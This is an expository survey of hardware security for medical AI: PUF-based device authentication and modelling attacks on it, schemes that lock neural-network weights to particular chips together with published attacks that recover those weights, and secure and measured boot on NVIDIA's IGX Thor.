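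Designers have tried to hide the weights by combining several arbiter PUFs. An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to all of them and releases a single bit, which is 1 if an odd number of them answered 1. The same attack modelled a nine-part version one part at a time, using 75,000 pairs that took about 57 hours to collect. Each part's model was just over 96% accurate. If their errors are independent, the combined answer would be right about 75% of the time, and the model would get past the server on roughly half its attempts. The chip's own noise builds up across the nine parts in the same way, so the server cannot simply require more accurate answers.

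### Designs that claim to resist learning

Papers on newer PUFs often present a low attack score as evidence of security. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) tested five kinds of attack model on its circuit. All of them memorised the training data almost perfectly, but the best predicted only 53.27% of bits in new responses.

Such scores have a poor record. Fei and colleagues list the Interpose PUF, which its designers proposed in 2018 and attackers broke in 2020, and a feed-forward design that lasted from 2020 to 2024. Both fell to attacks built for their particular structure. A new circuit may look safe only because nobody has yet written the right attack for it, and good results on randomness tests do not predict how it will fare. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) adds that accuracy means little without the number of pairs behind it, and defines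 a breaking point

$$n_{\text{break}} = \min\{n : \text{Acc}(n) \ge \tau\}$$

which is the smallest number of pairs that gives an attacker the accuracy $\tau$ needed to pass.

*Chip-scale reconfigurable carbon nanotube physical unclonable functions* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a PUF with nine carbon-nanotube transistors, each of which can be set to any of 32 memory states. This gives $32^9$ possible settings, more than $10^{13}$. A voltage pulse produces nine currents, and a converter turns each current into 12 bits, for a 108-bit response. The team built the chips and trained two attack programs on data from 20,000 responses. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, predicted 62.61% of bits correctly, and a generative neural network predicted 51.31%.

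A score of 62.61% means about 40 of the 108 bits are wrong. The chip's own readings differ by less than 1%, so a server could easily reject the forgery. But neither program received the transistor settings, which an eavesdropper would also see unless the server encrypted them. XGBoost had to predict one response from another, and the neural network started from random input.

The circuit may allow a much simpler attack. If each transistor's current depends only on its own state, the attacker could observe every transistor in every state with 32 well-chosen settings, or a few hundred random ones, instead of exploring $10^{13}$. The attacker could then look up the rest in a table. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their demonstration simulated self-driving cars in Hong Kong and included no medical devices.

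### What the server has to keep

Even if nobody can model a PUF, the size of the server's list of challenge-response pairs is a practical problem. Suppose a wearable logs in once an hour for five years and answers 256 challenges each time. Its maker would have to record about 11 million pairs before shipping it. With 64-bit challenges, the list would take up about 91 megabytes, and the lists for 10,000 such sensors would take up almost a terabyte.

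Li and Zhuang (2025) argue in *Rethinking PUF Design for Scalable Edge AI* that designers should make physical unclonable functions (PUFs) that an authorised party can model. The maker would train a model of each chip at enrolment, and the server would store that model instead of a list of the chip's challenge-response pairs. For a 64-stage arbiter PUF, the model is 64 numbers, which fit in a few hundred bytes.

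They also argue that the list lets an attacker impersonate the server by recording a challenge and its answer, then sending the sensor the same challenge later. To detect this, the sensor would need enough memory to store every challenge it had received. A model would prevent this because the server could predict the answer to any challenge, including one the sensor had just picked at random, whereas a list gives the server only the answers recorded on it.

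Letting only the maker build a model is difficult. The maker could read the PUF's raw signals through a connection in the factory, then cut that connection by blowing a fuse. Alternatively, the chip could scramble its responses except during enrolment. The maker could also repeat each challenge many times. If the answer keeps changing, the sum behind it is close to zero, which reveals more about the weights than the answer alone. Li and Zhuang offer these as research directions, without experiments, and ask how a maker could be sure that the open mode never comes back. A stolen model would also be worse than a stolen list, since it answers every future challenge.

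Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Programmable Twin PUFs Via Photovoltaic Energy Harvesting During The Pre-Wafer-Dicing Stage*, eliminate the server by making two neighbouring chips with the same fingerprint. Before cutting the silicon wafer, they connect transistors on either side of the cut and shine an LED on them, which raises the voltage until some transistors break down. The failures are random, but the connected transistors fail in a matching pattern. Each chip then carries its own copy of the fingerprint, so the two can authenticate each other without a stored list.

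*Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* (MIT News) reports that the two halves of a prototype pair matched with more than 98% reliability. It suggests using such a pair in a swallowable sensor pill and the patch that receives its signal. If 98% is the share of matching bits, a 128-bit key would match fully only about 8% of the time without error correction. The pairing is also permanent, which suits a single-use pill, but sensors that a ward swaps between monitors or that have to log in to a hospital server would need another method.

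### A cross-hospital login, message by message

Some medical protocols avoid modelling attacks by never sending a PUF response. *Provably secure and lightweight blockchain based cross hospital authentication scheme* (Xie and Ding, 2025) describes one that lets a doctor at one hospital connect to a patient's device registered at another. The patient's device contains the PUF and gathers data from sensors on the body. The hospitals jointly run a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can alter. Each hospital has a registration centre and two smart contracts, one for doctors and one for patients' devices. These contracts are programs that run automatically and write to the blockchain.

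The session key comes from an elliptic-curve exchange. Both sides use a publicly known point $P$ on a curve. Multiplying it by a secret number $c$ gives another point, $cP$, but nobody can practically work out $c$ from the result. If one side sends $cP$ and the other sends $dP$, both can calculate $cdP$, while an eavesdropper cannot.

A patient's device registers as follows:

1. It picks a random number $a$ and sends $aP$ to the registration centre, which lets the two of them encrypt what follows.
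2. The centre gives the device an identity, $PID$, and passes it to the patients' contract.
3. The contract combines the identity with its own master secret $K$ to make a login secret, $PV = h(PID \,\|\, K)$, where $h$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. It also encrypts the identity under $K$ to make a temporary name. The centre sends both to the device.
4. The device picks one PUF challenge, reads the response $Res$ and stores $SP = PV \oplus Res$ in place of the login secret.

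The doctor registers with a name, a password and a fingerprint, and the doctors' contract issues a similar login secret and temporary name. The doctor's device stores both, masked with the password and a key that a fuzzy extractor derives from the fingerprint.

A login then takes five steps:

1. The doctor's device recovers its login secret, picks a random $c$ and sends $cP$ to the doctors' contract. With it goes an encrypted packet containing the login secret, the doctor's temporary name, the patient device's identity and the time.
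2. The doctors' contract checks the secret and the time, writes the temporary name and $cP$ to the blockchain and alerts the patient's device. It also sends the doctor a new temporary name for next time.
3. The patient's device repeats its stored challenge and recovers $PV = SP \oplus Res$. It picks a random $d$ and calculates the session key $SK = h(PID \,\|\, DID \,\|\, cdP)$, where $DID$ is the doctor's temporary name. It sends the patients' contract its own temporary name, $dP$, a packet encrypted with $PV$ and a hash for checking the session key.
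4. The patients' contract decrypts the temporary name, recalculates $PV$ from $K$ and checks the packet. It writes $dP$ and the check hash to the blockchain and sends the device a new temporary name.
5. The doctor's device reads $dP$, calculates the same session key and compares the hash.

The patient's device stores only 800 bits: its identity, its temporary name, the challenge and the masked login secret. The doctor's device stores 1,032 bits. The contracts keep no list of devices because they can recalculate any login secret from the master secret $K$, so anyone who steals $K$ can impersonate every patient device registered with that contract, regardless of the devices' PUFs. The design assumes that the contracts and the registration centre are trustworthy. Even if $K$ were stolen, recorded sessions would stay private, because each session key depends on $c$ and $d$, which are never transmitted.

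An eavesdropper gets no PUF responses to learn from. But the device must reproduce its response exactly, and Xie and Ding correct errors in the doctor's fingerprint but not in the PUF. If each of 256 bits had a 1% chance of flipping, the device would recover the right secret about 8% of the time. A working version would need helper data to correct these errors, as an SRAM PUF does. Some values also change names between the published steps, so a programmer would have to work out which value each step means.

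The security proof provides little evidence about the PUF. It uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as perfectly random, and shows that an attacker is very unlikely to distinguish the session key from a random number. The attacker in the proof can read the memory of the doctor's device but not the patient's. The paper gives only an informal argument about whether a thief could extract the login secret from a stolen patient device.

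### Repairs of earlier repairs

A published proof has rarely settled whether a protocol in this field is secure. In *Provably Secure and Lightweight Patient Monitoring Protocol for Wireless Body Area Network*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) found several ways to attack a 2021 protocol that used only hashes and simple bit operations. Its designers, Alzahrani and colleagues, had themselves found flaws in a protocol from 2019.

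An attacker who listens to two logins in a row knows every input to a check hash except the sensor's identity, and can try identities until the hash matches. The paper gives the identity's length as 32 bits and the time per hash as 0.068 milliseconds on a desktop computer, so trying them all would take less than three and a half days. An attacker can also lock a sensor out by blocking the last message of a login. The server replaces its shared secrets before it knows that the sensor has received the new ones, so if that message is lost, the two sides no longer match and every later login fails. On a ward, a moment of radio jamming could lock out a heart monitor until someone registered it again. A thief who copied the server's table could also calculate session keys from recorded traffic.

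Xie and colleagues repaired the protocol with an elliptic-curve exchange and a PUF that masks the sensor's stored secret. The server's table now holds only identities, and a lost message does no harm. The calculated cost rose from 0.680 to 16.230 milliseconds, about 24 times as much. They checked the result with ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and proved a limit on the attacker's advantage:

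$$\text{Adv} \le \frac{(q_S+q_E)^2}{n} + \frac{q_H^2}{2^{l_h}} + 2\,\text{Adv}^{\text{CDH}} + 2\,\text{Adv}^{\text{PUF}}$$

The first two terms are the chance that random values or hashes coincide, given how many messages and hashes the attacker tries. The third is the chance of calculating $cdP$ from $cP$ and $dP$. The last is the chance of breaking the PUF, which the proof does not quantify. Fei and colleagues object that protocol designers tend to assume that a PUF resists attack instead of showing it. The repair also hashes the PUF response without first correcting errors, so a single flipped bit would lock the sensor out.

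The cycle continued in 2024, when Palaniswamy and Karati, in *QPTA*, replaced a 2023 healthcare login that used PUFs, arguing that a quantum computer could break it. Karati was also an author of the 2023 login. A large quantum computer would also defeat the elliptic-curve exchanges in the 2023 repair and the cross-hospital scheme. Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues (2026), in *Always On Trust for Remote Cardiac Monitoring*, use two newer standards designed to resist quantum attacks, ML-KEM-768 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-65 for signatures. Their wearable heart sensor also has a PUF that changes its behaviour after every successful login, which makes old responses less useful for training a model.

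### Milliseconds on paper, seconds on a board

None of these protocols comes with results from routine hospital use. The evidence consists of proofs, simulations and prototypes:

| Design | What the team tested | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Ding | Proof, simulated hospitals, operations timed on a Raspberry Pi | 17.0 ms per login |
| Xie and colleagues | Proof, ProVerif, operations timed on a desktop processor | 16.2 ms per login |
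| Ahmed and colleagues | Prototype | 14.7 ms per login |
| Bathalapalli and colleagues | Development boards | 77 ms to extract a key, 1.1 s to validate |

The teams calculated the top two figures by timing each type of operation, such as a hash or a curve multiplication, multiplying each time by the number of operations, and adding the results. Neither figure includes the time to read the PUF or send data over a network. Xie and Ding's total includes only two encryptions or decryptions, although their published steps contain twelve. Counting all twelve would raise the total to about 22.5 milliseconds. Xie and Ding give the traffic for one login as 2,784 bits in one place and 5,288 in another. Ahmed and colleagues' scheme needs about 4.6 kilobytes, at least seven times as much, which matters because radio use drains a sensor's small battery.

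*PMsec 2.0*, by Bathalapalli, Mohanty and colleagues, describes a system built from real parts, including an arbiter-type PUF on a programmable chip, an SRAM PUF and a TPM. Validation took over a second, similar to the 1.2 to 1.5 seconds reported for the original *PMsec*. That delay is acceptable when a nurse attaches a monitor but slow for a device that logs in before every reading. The Raspberry Pi boards drew about 3 watts, far more than a wearable could supply for long. The team measured the PUF's 99.80% reliability only at 25 °C. They also did not determine how a PUF would affect the battery life of a pacemaker, which has to last eight to ten years.

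### A genuine sensor with a wrong reading

A successful login proves that a particular chip, or a good enough model of it, responded, but that chip may not be in the sensor. In Bathalapalli and colleagues' design, the PUF is in a gateway that serves all the devices on a patient's body and ties each one's identity to its network address. Software can change that address on many devices, so a fake sensor could take over a real one's identity behind a genuine gateway. The cross-hospital scheme also authenticates the device that collects the readings, not each sensor attached to it.

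A sensor with its own PUF can still send bad data. It can log in with a loose electrode, on the wrong patient or with altered firmware, because none of these changes the PUF's response. Ahmed and colleagues therefore add a separate program at the gateway to detect unusual behaviour. They report that 94.5% of its alarms were correct and that 2.3% of normal cases triggered an alarm. Both figures can hold only if at least 28% of the test cases were abnormal. If one session in 1,000 were abnormal, only about one alarm in 24 would be correct at the same false alarm rate, even if the program detected every abnormal session.

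Even when the sensor is authenticated, an AI model that checks its heart signal for dangerous rhythms may mistake noise from a loose electrode for a rhythm disturbance or miss a real disturbance in a clean recording.

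## A neural network locked to one chip

A device key can protect a model as well as identify a machine. Model binding aims to make a diagnostic model's weights usable only on a chosen chip or class of chips, so that a service engineer who copies them from a scanner's disk cannot use them on any other computer.

A vendor can bind a model to one chip in two ways. Weight encryption encrypts the weight file with a standard cipher, and the device decrypts it with its key before running the model. Weight obfuscation rearranges or alters the weights so that any computer can load the network, but the network gives good answers only with the key. The evidence on both methods comes from laboratory tests and simulations, mostly with public images and text, and not from systems in clinical use.

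### Noise or a rearranged network

With a standard cipher such as AES (Advanced Encryption Standard), decrypting a file with a 256-bit key that has even one wrong bit produces noise, just as a completely wrong key would. A thief therefore has to try whole keys, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A vendor with many customers can encrypt the large model file once under a random key, then encrypt that short key separately for each device.

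Encryption adds computation at run time because the device must decrypt the weights before using them. Obfuscation is meant to add less. Reordering a matrix's columns doesn't change its size, so ordinary hardware can still store it and multiply with it, and undoing the change takes little work.

Pan, Dong and colleagues proposed an early design for locking a neural network to one chip in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022). The vendor has a recorded list of the device's PUF responses, as a sensor's maker does. When the device requests a model, the vendor checks that the customer has paid, and each side proves to the other that it knows one of the stored responses. The vendor encrypts the model with that response as the key and sends it. The device regenerates the response from its PUF and decrypts the weights.

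The scrambling repeats two operations on each layer. Permutation moves the weights to new positions, and diffusion adds a different number to each weight or subtracts it. Both follow sequences from chaotic formulas. The one for permutation is

$$s_{i+1} = \lambda s_i (1 - s_i)$$

where the key sets $\lambda$ and the starting value $s_0$. A tiny change in either soon produces a completely different sequence. Pan and colleagues borrowed the method from image encryption, which they consider more efficient than AES.

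The method for deriving starting values from the key looks weak. As printed, the formulas use exclusive-or to combine many key bits into a single bit for each of five values, so only 32 settings are possible. This may be a notation error, but even if the formulas are meant to add the bits, a 128-bit key would give only about 12 million settings, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

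In software tests, scrambling every layer cut the accuracy of two small image classifiers to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Pan and colleagues then simulated a thief who had the scrambled model and 10% of the training data. Retraining raised accuracy to between 59% and 96%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 90% to 99% before scrambling. Part of this recovery is probably because the tasks are easy, since a few thousand labelled images are enough to train a fair digit classifier from scratch.

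Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, asked which features of ordinary hardware could supply a key. They suggest locking a diagnostic model to one MRI machine, and compare three fingerprints:

- The number of clock cycles that a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly gives at most 20 bits. Related cards can share a value, as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 did, so this locks a model to a family of chips.
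- Tiny rounding errors in a series of calculations differ between models of graphics processor. They also differ between software versions, so a routine update could lock a hospital out of its own model.
- An SRAM PUF can identify a single chip and gives enough bits for a strong key.

When a fingerprint is short enough to guess, shuffling the weights slows a thief more than encrypting them does. Decrypting an AES file with the wrong key produces evenly spread numbers, whereas real weights usually cluster around zero, so the thief can reject a wrong guess with a quick statistical check. Shuffled weights have the same statistics in any order, so the thief has to run the model on test data for each guess. At one second per test, trying every value of a 20-bit fingerprint would take about 12 days. Clifford and colleagues combine the advantages of both methods by reshaping the weights into evenly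 spread numbers before encrypting them, so that every wrong key produces plausible weights. A PUF key is long enough to make this step unnecessary.

Clifford and colleagues also tested soft locks, which make a model work badly on chips that lack some feature, such as support for a particular number format. Some of these locks were easy to undo. In one setting, about five rounds of retraining restored most of the accuracy, and in others, adding random noise to the weights was enough. They say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

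### Swapped columns in a binary network

In 2025 Rajendran and colleagues published a PUF-based lock for binarized neural networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. These networks are small and use little power, which would suit a wearable sensor. The weights are stored in resistive memory, which keeps its contents without power, so someone with the chip and the right laboratory tools can read them.

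The network in their demonstration recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images. It has three layers with 512 columns of weights each, followed by a layer that picks one of ten digits. The lock divides the columns into 256 neighbouring pairs and assigns one bit of a 256-bit PUF key to each pair. For columns $w_{2k}$ and $w_{2k+1}$ and key bit $R_k$, the stored order is

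$$(w_{2k},\, w_{2k+1}) \ \text{if } R_k = 0, \qquad (w_{2k+1},\, w_{2k}) \ \text{if } R_k = 1$$

The same swaps apply to the numbers that scale and shift each column's output. On the right device, the PUF regenerates the key and a second round of swaps restores the network. Without the key, accuracy fell from 96.04% to 52.96%. If each layer had its own key, a thief would have $2^{768}$ combinations to try.

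Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, showed that the thief can avoid nearly all of that work. They rebuilt the network, which reached 96.45%, and made 100 encrypted variants with different random keys. Their thief has the swapped weights, the network's design and 5,000 labelled digits, but not the PUF or its key. The attack recovered about 85% of the key bits and raised accuracy from 58% to 93%. Testing several bits together improved the result slightly but took longer:

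| Bits tested together | Variants | Key bits correct | Restored accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85.1% | 93.5% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 100 | 85.6% | 93.6% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 10 | 87.0% | 93.9% | 59 minutes |

The paper's abstract gives the time as a couple of minutes, which is faster than any of these averages.

The restored network has an error rate of 6.5%, nearly twice the original's 3.6%. A stolen diagnostic model in this condition could be more dangerous than one that failed completely, because it would appear to work.

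### Why a partly correct key helps

In the column-swapping scheme, each key bit controls its own pair of columns. Restoring one pair to the correct order usually makes the network slightly more accurate, even while many other pairs are still wrong, so a thief can test each bit separately. A 256-bit key therefore takes 512 tests, two per bit, instead of the $2^{256}$ needed to try every key. Each additional bit adds two tests instead of doubling the total.

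The thief sometimes guesses wrong, because each pair has a small effect that depends on which other pairs are out of place. On average, about 38 of the 256 bits stayed wrong. An AES key with that many errors would be worthless, since even a thief who knew that exactly 38 bits were wrong, but not which ones, would still have about $2^{151}$ keys to try. The thief doesn't need the exact key for the binary network, however.

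Clifford and colleagues avoid this failure by using the whole fingerprint to seed one random shuffle of all the weights. A single wrong bit then gives an unrelated order, so a thief learns nothing from a nearly correct guess. The column-swapping scheme also leaves about half the pairs unswapped, because about half the bits of a random key are 0. This helps explain why the locked network still read 58% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

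This tolerance for errors could help a designer. If 5% of the bits in a PUF reading were wrong, only about 13 pairs would be out of place, and the network might run well enough without error correction. But the tolerance also helps the thief, who does not need to get every bit right.

Basak and colleagues used random numbers as keys and ran everything on a server. They did not attack a PUF circuit, so even a noise-free PUF that was impossible to clone would not have changed their results.

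Their experiment was easier to attack than the full scheme in one respect: all three layers shared a key, so a correct guess could repair all three at once. With separate keys, the thief would have to find 768 bits, probably with a weaker signal for each. The team tested neither that case nor a variant of the lock that multiplies columns by −1 instead of swapping them. They also appear to have measured accuracy on the same 5,000 digits that guided the attack, which would slightly inflate the result.

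For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on the 5,000 digits, and it reached only 59%. That seems low, because one of Pan and colleagues' scrambled networks reached 88% after retraining on 6,000 digits, although binarized networks are harder to train. On a task this easy, stealing the weights may save a thief less effort than the gap between 59% and 93% suggests.

### A lock that ties the key bits together

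Two months later, *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presented a lock for large generative models that is designed to make partly correct keys useless. The vendor alters the weights in one block of the model. The customer's accelerator, a chip that multiplies large matrices quickly, contains a small circuit that shuffles values as they leave the multiplication unit. A secret key on the chip, which could come from a PUF, sets the shuffle so that it cancels the alteration. The vendor can publish the altered weights because the model runs correctly only on an accelerator with the right key.

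Large models hardly notice small random changes, so Li and colleagues look for the few neurons behind unusually large values, called outliers, on which the model depends heavily. Shuffling only these neurons would leave a familiar weakness, since a thief could restore most of the model by finding the right places for the most important ones. The vendor therefore first spreads the large values evenly across all the protected neurons with a matrix $R$. In simplified form, the locked part of the network calculates

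$$Y = \sigma(X W_{\text{up}})\, R\, K\, (K^{\top} R^{\top} W_{\text{down}})$$

Here $X$ is the input, $\sigma$ is the neurons' activation function, $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are the original weights, and $K$ is the shuffle that the key controls. $K^{\top}$ undoes $K$ and $R^{\top}$ undoes $R$, so the right key leaves the output unchanged. The vendor multiplies the matrices in the last bracket and ships only their product. With a wrong key, the matrices no longer cancel and the error spreads through all the protected values.

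The team tested language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and protected between 256 and 8,192 neurons. Without the right key, the models were unusable. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the amount of arithmetic. The strongest attack returned at most 86% of the neurons to their original positions when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. Random guessing would restore about 6%. When the team replaced shuffling with a lock that flips signs, the attack recovered the entire key for one of the models.

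These results support the design but do not prove it secure. Each attack was limited to two hours, and the team used a workstation with an ordinary graphics card, not an accelerator containing the lock. Like the PUFs that seemed to resist machine learning, the lock may be vulnerable to an attack designed for its structure.

Li and colleagues name two limits. Very small models lack strong outliers, so the lock is less effective on them, which matters for a bedside device with little memory. An attacker with enough computing power could also replace the locked block through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the locked block holds about 134 million weights, less than 2% of the total, and the rest are exposed.

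### Disguised weights on an ordinary accelerator

A TEE can hide weights while a model is running, but TEEs in ordinary processors are too slow for large models, and some have very little memory. Several research systems therefore use the TEE to store the secrets and do the steps that need little computation, while a graphics processor outside it does the large multiplications with disguised weights. For an input $X$ and weights $W$, the graphics processor receives a disguised matrix $\tilde{W}$ and returns $X\tilde{W}$, from which the TEE recovers $XW$.

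Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe a trade-off between security and computation in this arrangement. Adding a completely random matrix $M$ to the weights would hide them well, but the TEE would then have to subtract $XM$, which takes as much work to calculate as $XW$. Designers instead use methods that need less computation, such as shuffling or rescaling columns, changing a few entries, or adding a mask built from a small number of directions. Each of these methods leaves some structure in the exposed weights.

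Zhou and colleagues found that all these disguises leak the directions of the columns. A column of numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Shuffling changes the order of the arrows and rescaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. The other disguises cover only a small part of each arrow. A thief can also use a public model as a guide, because many private models start from one and change only slightly in training.

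The team tested five published schemes, and a combination of their techniques, on the language models BERT and Qwen2.5 and the image model ViT. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% when the thief had the undisguised weights. Training the public model on the same small set of examples, without the disguised weights, gave 62.5%. Changing the disguise regularly weakened the protection, because a thief could compare several versions of the same weights.

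Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that mixes both columns and rows, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single original one. This cut the copies' accuracy to 62%, with a running time similar to that of earlier schemes. But they tested the repair only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they do not claim it is secure in general.

ArrowCloak, the most elaborate of the five schemes, was designed to hide column directions by adding a different multiple of one secret direction to each column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that examining all the columns together reveals this shared direction. The attack needed only the public model and the disguised weights, and took less than 12 seconds on BERT.

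ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues found that this argument was backwards. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but the designers had only rewritten weight recovery to look like that problem.

One of the six models that Liu and colleagues recovered has a medical use, outlining polyps in colonoscopy images from the public Kvasir-SEG dataset. The original scored 89.6% on the Dice measure of overlap with the reference outlines, and the stolen copy scored 87.6%. The two models' outputs agreed 98.35% of the time. This was a laboratory test and involved no hospital system.

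Adding more secret directions weakens the attack but gives the TEE more work. For BERT on a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the results were:

| Secret directions | Copy agrees with original | TEE's extra arithmetic, relative to running the protected layers itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

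With 512 directions, the copy does no better than random guessing, but the trusted execution environment (TEE) does about as much arithmetic as it would running the protected layers itself.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke another part of such systems, the noise that some designs add to the data the TEE sends to the graphics processor. To save time, the TEE can prepare a few noise patterns at startup and combine them in new proportions for each use. If there are ten patterns, every combination lies within the same ten dimensions, so an attacker who sees enough of them can learn to filter the noise out.

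In a simulated system protecting LLaMA-3 8B, recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attacker gets an exact copy and needs no related public model. Using more patterns lengthens the attack only in proportion. Fresh noise would remove the flaw, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. In one test, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds to appear, up from 3.6.

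The same shortcut undermines a check that the accelerator is returning correct results. Two published systems, Soter and TSQP, hide test inputs with known answers among the real ones. Because the systems build these tests from a few fixed patterns, an attacker can recognise them, process them correctly and tamper with everything else. If a hospital relied on such a check, altered patient results could pass it.

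None of the three attacks breaks into the TEE. They all use information that the design deliberately sends outside it.

### What encryption leaves exposed

When the weights are encrypted using AES with a strong device key, a partly correct guess at the key does not help a thief. But the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, would avoid this, but Li and colleagues consider it far too computationally demanding for practical use. Pan and colleagues decrypt one layer at a time and keep the others encrypted in external memory. This shortens the time each layer is exposed, but an attacker who can read the chip's working memory throughout a run will still see all the weights.

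Clifford and colleagues do not consider attackers with physical access to the authorised machine. This is a serious gap when the hospital owns the machine. Encryption protects the model file on a stolen disk, in a backup or crossing a network. Once the model is running, the vendor depends on the device to keep the decrypted weights out of reach of other software and anyone probing the hardware.

A thief can also copy a model from its answers alone. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their locks do not prevent this, although copying this way can be costly. The 62.5% that Zhou and colleagues measured without the disguised weights gives some idea of how much a thief can learn from a few answers, since their thief labels a small set of examples by querying the protected model. More answers would normally give a better copy, and a radiology department collects them every day by using the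 model. Kiri and colleagues' cap on inferences would slow the copying, but it has to be high enough for the hospital to scan all its patients.

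## A bedside AI computer that reports how it started

A vendor that lets a hospital's machine decrypt its model relies on the software running on that machine. Secure boot blocks software that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot lets any software start but records what was started, and the machine can later sign that record and send it to the vendor.

The IGX Thor, a small computer for running AI close to cameras and sensors, can do both. Its maker, NVIDIA, sells it for medical devices among other uses, offers up to ten years of support, and says medical imaging companies are adopting it. It shares a processor module design with the Jetson Thor, and both succeed the earlier Orin generation. Most of what follows comes from NVIDIA's technical documentation, which describes what a device maker can switch on but doesn't show how any hospital's machine is set up.

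### Signatures from the fuses to the kernel

Secure boot starts with the BootROM, unchangeable code built into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the BootROM checks the signature on the first boot programs against information in the chip's fuses, and each program then checks the next. On Thor, the fuses contain a single hash covering 16 public keys. The device maker can sign a boot program with any of the 16 keys and later revoke up to 15 of them, for example after a leak. NVIDIA's *Step-by-Step for Enabling Secure Boot* recommends creating all 16 at the start, because the maker can burn the fuses only once.

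The fuses protect the chain as far as UEFI, the firmware that finds and starts the operating system. UEFI then uses its own database of trusted keys. For a machine running a standard version of Ubuntu Linux, which the company Canonical publishes, the chain is:

| Software | Signer | Location of the key or hash that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Early boot programs and UEFI | Device maker | Fuses |
| Shim, a small first loader | Microsoft | UEFI database |
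| GRUB, the main loader, and the Linux kernel | Canonical | Shim |
| Kernel modules, such as drivers | Canonical | Kernel |

The inference program and the model's weights are not in this table. The kernel loads them as ordinary files, so the device maker has to add a separate check, for example by having the kernel verify the disk partition that holds them against a signed hash.

Trusting Microsoft's key also allows more software to run than a device maker might expect. A thief who can reach the boot menu could start the machine from a USB drive containing ordinary Ubuntu, because all its signatures would be valid. NVIDIA's guide has users install the operating system from a USB drive after turning on secure boot. Secure boot therefore shows that an approved publisher signed the software, but not that it is the right software for a medical device.

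The keys also need updating. Two of the Microsoft certificates in the guide expired in June 2026, so the guide instructs device makers to add the 2023 replacements as well. A machine without them may not be able to start newer versions of the shim, which matters for equipment that a hospital keeps for ten years.

### A record that software cannot rewrite

A TPM keeps its record of the startup in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the old value:

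$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

A toy version, with simple arithmetic in place of the hash function $H$, shows the effect. Suppose the TPM multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The register starts at 0, and someone then alters the kernel, which changes its measurement from 85 to 86:

| Software measured | Original measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
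|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 85 | 893 | 86 | 894 |
| Inference program | 630 | 397 | 630 | 428 |

The last program is the same in both cases, but the final value differs because the altered kernel is already part of the total. With this toy formula, an attacker could restore the original 397 by loading a program whose measurement is 599. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a program.

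The bootloader measures the kernel before running it, so a malicious kernel cannot remove its own measurement. This protection works only if the first program to run is trustworthy. On Jetson machines that run the TPM as firmware, the TPM is not ready when the earliest programs start, so they write their measurements to an event log and the TPM adds them to its registers later. An attacker who replaced one of those early programs could log false measurements. NVIDIA's design relies on secure boot to prevent this.

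A verifier also needs to know which values to expect. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* provides a script that calculates the value for the early boot programs from their files, so a device maker can work it out before shipping. For the registers that UEFI fills, the documentation refers to the event log, which lists each measurement separately. A verifier can repeat the calculation from the log and compare the result with the signed register, and the two won't match if someone has edited the log.

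### The TPM's identity, quotes and sealed keys

Register values prove little unless the verifier knows they come from a genuine TPM. Each TPM therefore has an endorsement key, and its manufacturer issues a certificate for that key.

NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes where this key comes from on Orin. The factory burns a random 256-bit secret, $K_0$, into the chip's fuses, along with a serial number $s$. At startup the chip passes the secret through a chain of key derivation functions:

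$$A = \text{KDF}(K_0, s), \quad B = \text{KDF}(A, c_1), \quad C = \text{KDF}(B, c_2), \quad E = \text{KDF}(C, s, r)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $r$ is a random number that the factory stores in an encrypted file on the device. The TPM generates its endorsement key from $E$. Anyone who learned $E$ could imitate this TPM but could not derive $K_0$ from it.

The factory has to request the certificate before the device first starts, so its server creates the secret and does the same calculation in advance. NVIDIA tells manufacturers to delete $K_0$ afterwards, but someone who copied the factory's files before the deletion could impersonate every machine in the batch. The tool that creates the secrets can also give a whole batch the same $K_0$. NVIDIA's production instructions require a different one for each device, because extracting a shared $K_0$ from one machine would help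 an attacker impersonate the rest.

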